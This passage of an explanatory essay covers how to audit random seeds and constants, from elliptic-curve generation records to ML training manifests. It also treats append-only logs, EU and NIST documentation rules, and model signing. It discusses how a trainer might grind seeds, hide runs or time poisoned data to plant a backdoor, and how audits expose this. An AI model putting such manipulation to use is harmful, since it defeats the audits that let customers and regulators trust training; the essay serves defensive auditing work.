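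Researchers can avoid suspicion by planning the number of seeds. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the spread, then calculating how many are needed. Bao and Bindschaedler give the approximate rule of 16/d² runs per method, where d is the expected gain in standard deviations. A gain of 2.5 standard deviations needs about three runs per method, or four to allow for the uncertainty of estimating the spread from so few runs. Researchers with a real improvement that large can therefore demonstrate it with far fewer than 100 runs.

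### Models that are trained only once

These checks are hard to apply to a large language model, because nobody will repeat a training run that cost millions of dollars. The developer also can't afford to do 100 such runs and pick the best, but can still try many seeds in the shorter fine-tuning that follows, or in the final tests.

A reviewer can estimate the spread from smaller models, but it may be different for larger ones. The two unusual runs that van der Wal and colleagues found were both at the largest size they studied. A reviewer can also repeat only the end of a run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of training three times for a model of 1.6 billion weights, with different data each time. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. This probably understates the spread between full runs, because all three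 shared the first 90 per cent of training.

Repeating the final tests takes far less computation than training. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 sampling seeds each, without changing the models' weights. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small mathematics tests. The upper figures are probably ranges, since independent answers to 30 questions can't give a standard deviation above about 9. Even so, the improvements claimed for several newer models were within the variation in the original model's scores across sampling seeds.

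Averaging many answers per question removes most of this noise. According to *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), averages over 16, 32 and 64 attempts at one 30-question test had standard deviations of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points. A reviewer can therefore expose a lucky test run with little compute by repeating the test, but this can't expose a lucky training seed, because every repeat uses the same chosen weights. New test questions partly solve that problem, because they remove any advantage that came from luck with the old ones.

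The reviewer also needs the logs of abandoned runs, and computing records can help to check whether those logs are complete. If one fine-tuning run takes 200 GPU-hours and an account's records show 10,000 GPU-hours for the project, the developer completed at most 50 such runs on that account. The best of 50 runs scores on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a lead of that size may be luck. The developer could have done other runs on a different account, so this limit is reliable only if the records are complete.

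## What to write down, and who requires it

An auditor can count abandoned training runs or rejected curves only if somebody recorded them at the time. Nobody kept such a record for the NIST curves, though a page and a log file would have been enough, and it took 29 years to trace their seeds.

### The record for a constant

The informational internet document RFC 7748, *Elliptic Curves for Security* (Langley, 2016), specifies Curve25519 and a larger curve, Curve448. Its appendix on how to generate the curves is one of the better records in use, though it still has gaps:

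| Entry | What a full record contains | The appendix to RFC 7748 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the constant does, and what a dishonest value would gain | A short statement that the procedure should be objective |
| Selection criteria | Every test, with a reason for it | Most tests and reasons, but little about the choice of prime |
| Rejected alternatives | Other methods the designers considered | One |
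| Code | The program and the software version | Short scripts, no version |
| Inputs | Everything the program reads | The prime p |
| Output log | Every candidate, with the reason for rejecting it | None |
| Names and dates | Who ran the search, and when | Authors and contributors, but no date for the search |

The script tries A = 6, 10, 14 and so on, because A − 2 must be divisible by 4. For Curve25519, it stops at the first A for which the number of points on the curve is 8 times a prime and the number on its twist is 4 times a prime. The published value, 486,662, is the 121,665th candidate. A second script chooses the base point by taking the smallest coordinate that works, so the record also covers this choice, which nobody has explained for P-256.

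Repeating the search would take about 34 hours at one second per point count. If the designers had published a log with the point count of every rejected candidate, a reader could have checked a random sample of lines in a few minutes. At about 100 bytes a line, the log would have been only 12 megabytes.

The script also doesn't test three further security criteria listed in the appendix, including the minimum discriminant from SafeCurves, so a reader has to check those separately. It calls xrange, a function that Python dropped in version 3, so current versions of Sage, the algebra program the script was written for, can't run it without changes. This is easy to fix, but it shows why a record should name the software version.

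The appendix also gives a different reason from the one Bernstein gave in 2006 for skipping 358,990 and 464,586. Under the 2016 rule, these values fail because the number of points is 4 times a prime on the curve and 8 times a prime on the twist, and the rule requires the reverse. Langley explains that a smaller factor on the twist saves programmers an extra check. Both reasons are sound and lead to the same curve, but the 2016 reason was written ten years after the choice. A reviewer should count both rules among the designer's options.

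Designers can avoid this by publishing their criteria first. The IETF's *ECC NUMS Curves and Curve Generation* (2014), an early draft for a different set of curves, lists its requirements separately from the generation procedure. One requires the prime's size to be a multiple of 8 bits, because sizes like the 521 bits of P-521 cause problems for programmers. Readers can disagree with that reason only because the designers wrote it down.

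### The record for a training run

A training run needs a longer record, usually called a manifest, which the training program should write automatically. Here is a shortened one for an invented company that trains a small model to assess loan applications:

| Line in the manifest | Check it makes possible |
|---|---|
| **Inputs:** SHA-256 hashes of the code (4b1e…), configuration (c07d…) and ordered data list (91fa…) | Confirm that a replay uses the same files |
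| **Commitment:** hash of the line above, in a public log since 09:12 UTC on 2 March | Confirm that the inputs were final before the seed existed |
| **Master seed:** SHA-256 of the commitment, the run number and the first drand value after 12:00 UTC on 3 March | Recompute the seed |
| **Component seeds:** SHA-256 of the master seed and a label, such as "data order", plus a worker number where several processes share a task | Regenerate each kind of random draw separately |
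| **Generator and software:** Philox, PyTorch 2.9.1, CUDA 12.8, eight H100 GPUs | Set up a matching machine |
| **First draws:** hash of the initial weights (e83c…) and the numbers of the first ten training examples | Detect a seed that the code ignored |
| **Runs:** three started; run 1 stopped at step 1,200 (disk full), run 2 at step 9,000 (loss diverged), run 3 published | Count the trainer's choices and compare them with computing bills |
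| **Restarts:** run 3, at step 14,000, after a power failure | Replay the segments on both sides |
| **Checkpoints:** one hash every 1,000 steps | Replay any segment |
| **Signature:** head of training, 19 March, with an outside time stamp | Establish who vouches for the record, and since when |

Choosing among three runs gives the company at most 1.6 bits of freedom, even if it invented the full disk and the diverging loss as excuses to restart.

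The worker numbers matter because large jobs use many processes. In older versions of PyTorch, a common training library, every data-loading process could start with the same copy of the NumPy random generator and then apply identical "random" changes to different images. Someone who knew the master seed but not the library version would have trouble reproducing that mistake, or even noticing it.

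### How records fail

Someone who writes a record afterwards relies on memory and knows which result needs defending. The story about the joke phrase behind the NIST seeds was wrong, even though it came from the person best placed to know. A training program should therefore record each event in the manifest as it happens, and a person should add only the explanations.

A record can also be accurate but incomplete. The P-256 specification gives a seed that anyone can check, but omits that candidate 876 in the same run was also acceptable. Similarly, a training manifest can describe the published run accurately and leave out the other 99. If the "runs" line is missing, an auditor should treat the number of runs as unknown rather than assume there was only one.

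In machine learning, the recorded seed may not be the one the program used. A configuration file might contain the seed 7 while a data-loading function shuffles with a fixed seed of 0. Or a testing routine might reset the global generator to seed 0 every 1,000 steps, repeating the same dropout pattern. Programmers often add such lines while debugging and forget to remove them, so a dishonest trainer could add one on purpose and call it an accident. The "first draws" line helps because it records the generator's output as well as the requested seed. To catch a later reset, the program can log a hash of the generator's state at every checkpoint.

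The trainer normally owns the computer that stores the log, so it can delete abandoned runs or change dates before the auditor arrives. A signature doesn't prevent this, because the trainer can sign the edited version.

### Logs that the trainer can't rewrite

In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without others noticing. The simplest kind chains the entries by their hashes, as NIST's beacon does.

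A toy hash chain multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the new entry and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Starting from 0, the entries 12, 45 and 30 give the hashes 12, 68 and 31. If somebody later changes 45 to 46, the hashes become 12, 69 and 41, so anyone who noted the final 31 will see that an earlier entry has changed. With a real hash function, nobody can find a different series of entries that leads to the same final hash.

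If the trainer holds the only copy of the chain, they can change it and recalculate every hash in a moment, so somebody else has to keep the latest hash. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that web browsers use to monitor website certificates, does this at large scale. Its logs arrange entries in a Merkle tree, so a person needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to verify that a log of a million entries contains a particular one. A second kind of proof shows that today's log is yesterday's log plus new entries. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, so observers need to compare the latest hashes they have received.

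An outside time stamp is simpler. The trainer sends a hash of the file to a time-stamping service, which signs the hash together with the current time. Alternatively, the trainer can put the hash in a Bitcoin transaction, which dates it to within an hour or two. Neither method reveals the file. A time stamp proves that the file existed by a certain time, but the file could be much older. A beacon value sets the earliest possible start, because nobody could have started a run from that value before the beacon published it. If the seed is derived from a beacon and the checkpoints are time-stamped, the auditor knows that training took place between the beacon's publication and the time stamps.

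The log can expose hidden runs if the trainer has to register each run before the beacon value that seeds it appears. An unregistered run has no valid seed, so the trainer can't publish it. A trainer who wants to pick the best of 100 runs must first make 100 public entries. The trainer could spread these over several names, so each entry should identify the customer and the project, and the customer should refuse runs registered elsewhere.

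None of this guarantees that an entry is true, since a trainer can log a false data hash on time. The log still helps because its entries are permanent, so the trainer can't change them once an auditor starts replaying segments.

### What cryptographic standards require

NIST began reviewing its procedures in November 2013, two months after the press reports about Dual EC. The rules it later adopted (NIST, 2016) require specifications of new algorithms to give the reasons for the design, including "a description of the provenance of any constants". NIST also promises to publish comments on its drafts, explain every substantial change and keep draft federal standards open for comment for at least 90 days.

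This rule would have required NIST to write something about the points in Dual EC. But it doesn't define provenance or require code, a seed or a list of rejected candidates. The NSA's statement that it had generated P and Q in a secure, classified way would arguably count as a description. NIST does promise to name the NSA as the designer of any algorithm the NSA supplies, although the law can prevent NIST from naming individual employees.

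The rule covers new algorithms, so it didn't require NIST to find the origin of the P-256 seed. NIST said in 2014 that it would also examine its older standards. *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, a NIST project page last updated in August 2025, describes a review of older publications that began in 2021. The page still presents the 2016 report as the current process. This public written rule about constants is stricter than anything that applies to seeds in machine learning.

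### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to document how they trained them. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the training methods and the main design choices, but not random seeds. A company that releases a model's weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An open model can therefore come with no information about its seeds.

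Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which has no field for a seed. The closest field is for a description of the training process, with a recommended length of 400 words. The sample answer begins with the statement that the model "is initialized with randomly selected weights", and an auditor can't tell from this who selected them or how.

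Some other fields would help an auditor a little. Companies should supply evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, if they have it. They also report computing time in GPU-days, but may round it to one significant figure. An entry of 400,000 GPU-days could mean anything from 350,000 to 450,000, so the rounding could conceal hundreds of fine-tuning runs.

The public doesn't see the form. The EU's AI Office gets the authenticity and training-process entries only on request, and national authorities have to ask through the AI Office. Companies that build products on the model receive neither entry automatically, although they are the most exposed to a backdoor. The Act also requires a public summary of the training data, but the summary's template covers the data's sources, not the order in which it was used in training.

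By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show another way that it meets the transparency rules. The Act lets the Commission request further information that it needs to assess compliance, so an official who suspected a manipulated seed could ask for more than the form contains, though the company could supply the seed only if it had kept it.

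### Security guidance, signatures and lists of components

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) comes closer to the manifest above. It recommends that developers publish hashes or signatures for a model and its components, document the entire training process, and track the libraries and frameworks they used. It also suggests recording build tool versions. It doesn't mention random seeds and gives training documentation its lowest priority.

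The guidance is voluntary, and NIST describes it as a starting point instead of a checklist. NIST acknowledges that tracking is harder for trained weights than for source code. It advises developers to write down which parts their security practices don't cover, so a developer who can't account for some of the random draws could list them. In January 2026, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) still listed a plan to link these practices to its main catalogue of security controls as "resources pending".

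Model signing gives developers a standard way to protect such a record from undetected changes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a file that lists the hash of every part of a model, with one digital signature over the whole list. The format has no field for seeds and leaves descriptive fields for later versions, but a trainer can already include the manifest as one of the listed files. Anyone who receives the model could then check that the manifest is the one the trainer signed.

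The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, since an insider could alter the weights in between. It treats every signed statement as a claim by a named party, such as "company A states that it made model X by process P". The signature proves who made the claim, so customers know whom to stop trusting if it turns out to be false. However, they can't check the claim without replaying the training.

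A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for an SBOM for AI, which supplement the general list for all software. The guidance is voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026), and the French cybersecurity agency expects it to change (ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). Customers usually receive an SBOM from their supplier, and the public may never see it.

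A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists components, so a buyer can use it to find out which pre-trained model a developer started from. That model's seeds matter too. Seeds are settings rather than components, so a buyer who wants them should request them explicitly. SPDX, a common SBOM format, has a general field for training settings where a supplier could put them.

### Conferences and open training projects

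Conferences have asked about seeds for longer than governments have. The checklist for AAAI, a large AI conference, covers whether authors describe how they set seeds well enough for others to replicate the results, and the number of runs behind each result. NeurIPS, another large conference, asks about error bars and computing resources in its checklist. It also tells authors to disclose whether the project used more computation than the reported experiments, for example on failed ones. NeurIPS publishes the checklist answers with the paper.

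Authors complete these checklists themselves, and reviewers rarely have time to repeat a run. NeurIPS also accepts the answer "no" if the authors give a reason. The checklists help honest researchers remember to report failed runs, but they don't prevent a dishonest researcher from ticking a box falsely.

Open training projects publish much more than any of these rules require. For its 2023 Pythia models, the research group EleutherAI released the data, the exact order of the examples and 154 checkpoints per model. The first checkpoint contains the initial weights, so an auditor can try to regenerate them from the seed before replaying any training. Ten more checkpoints fall within the first 512 steps, and the rest come every 1,000 steps. The later PolyPythias project labelled its extra runs seed 1 to seed 9, which left almost no room to choose favourable seeds. Gensyn's OPEN-1B goes further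 in supporting replay by publishing a hash for every training step.

| Source of the record | Covers seeds or constants? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's process for cryptographic standards | Origin of constants | Everyone |
| European Commission form | No | AI Office, and national authorities through it, on request |
| NIST's AI development guidance | No | Whoever the developer chooses |
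| Maruseac and colleagues' signing format | Only if the trainer adds a file | Anyone who receives the model |
| AAAI checklist | How authors set seeds | Reviewers |
| Pythia and OPEN-1B | Seeds, data order and checkpoints | Everyone |

Even these projects chose their own seeds instead of taking them from a beacon. They are also small by commercial standards, with Pythia's largest model having 12 billion weights. No developer of a leading commercial model has published a comparable record.

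### What can stay secret

Designers have little reason to keep the search program for a cryptographic constant secret. The constant is public, everyone relies on it, and an honest search reveals nothing that an attacker could use. If a designer refuses to publish the program, users have to trust the designer when they could have checked a short file instead.

A company that trains a model has better reasons for secrecy. Its data may include licensed books or medical records, and its checkpoints would save a competitor months of work. But the seed itself reveals almost nothing, because nobody can reconstruct the model from a 32-byte master seed without the code and data. The company can therefore publish the seed, its derivation, the number of runs and the hashes, and show the hashed files only to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

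A list of training-file hashes can reveal whether a company trained on a particular book, because the book's publisher could hash its own copy and look for a match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to each file before hashing it, as in a commit-and-reveal protocol, and giving those strings only to the auditor. Whether a company should be able to keep this information from the publisher is a question for copyright law.

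Some seeds must stay private. In differentially private training, anyone who knows the seed can calculate the protective noise and subtract it. The company should derive that noise from a separate secret seed, publish a commitment to that seed, and let the auditor check it on a secure machine. To stop the company from grinding the seed, the auditor can contribute a random value after the commitment, and the program can hash that value with the secret seed.

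If outsiders know the data order before the company has collected its data, someone who controls a few of the source web pages could try to place harmful examples where they have the most effect. The company can prevent this by taking the seed from a beacon after the data is final, and can then publish the seed immediately.

When access to the files is confidential, the public can't check them and has to trust the auditor instead of the trainer. An auditor who depends on the company for future work may not check carefully. Customers can reduce this risk by choosing the auditor themselves and requiring a published list of the segments the auditor replayed, with the hash obtained for each. A second auditor can then replay some of those segments and compare the hashes.
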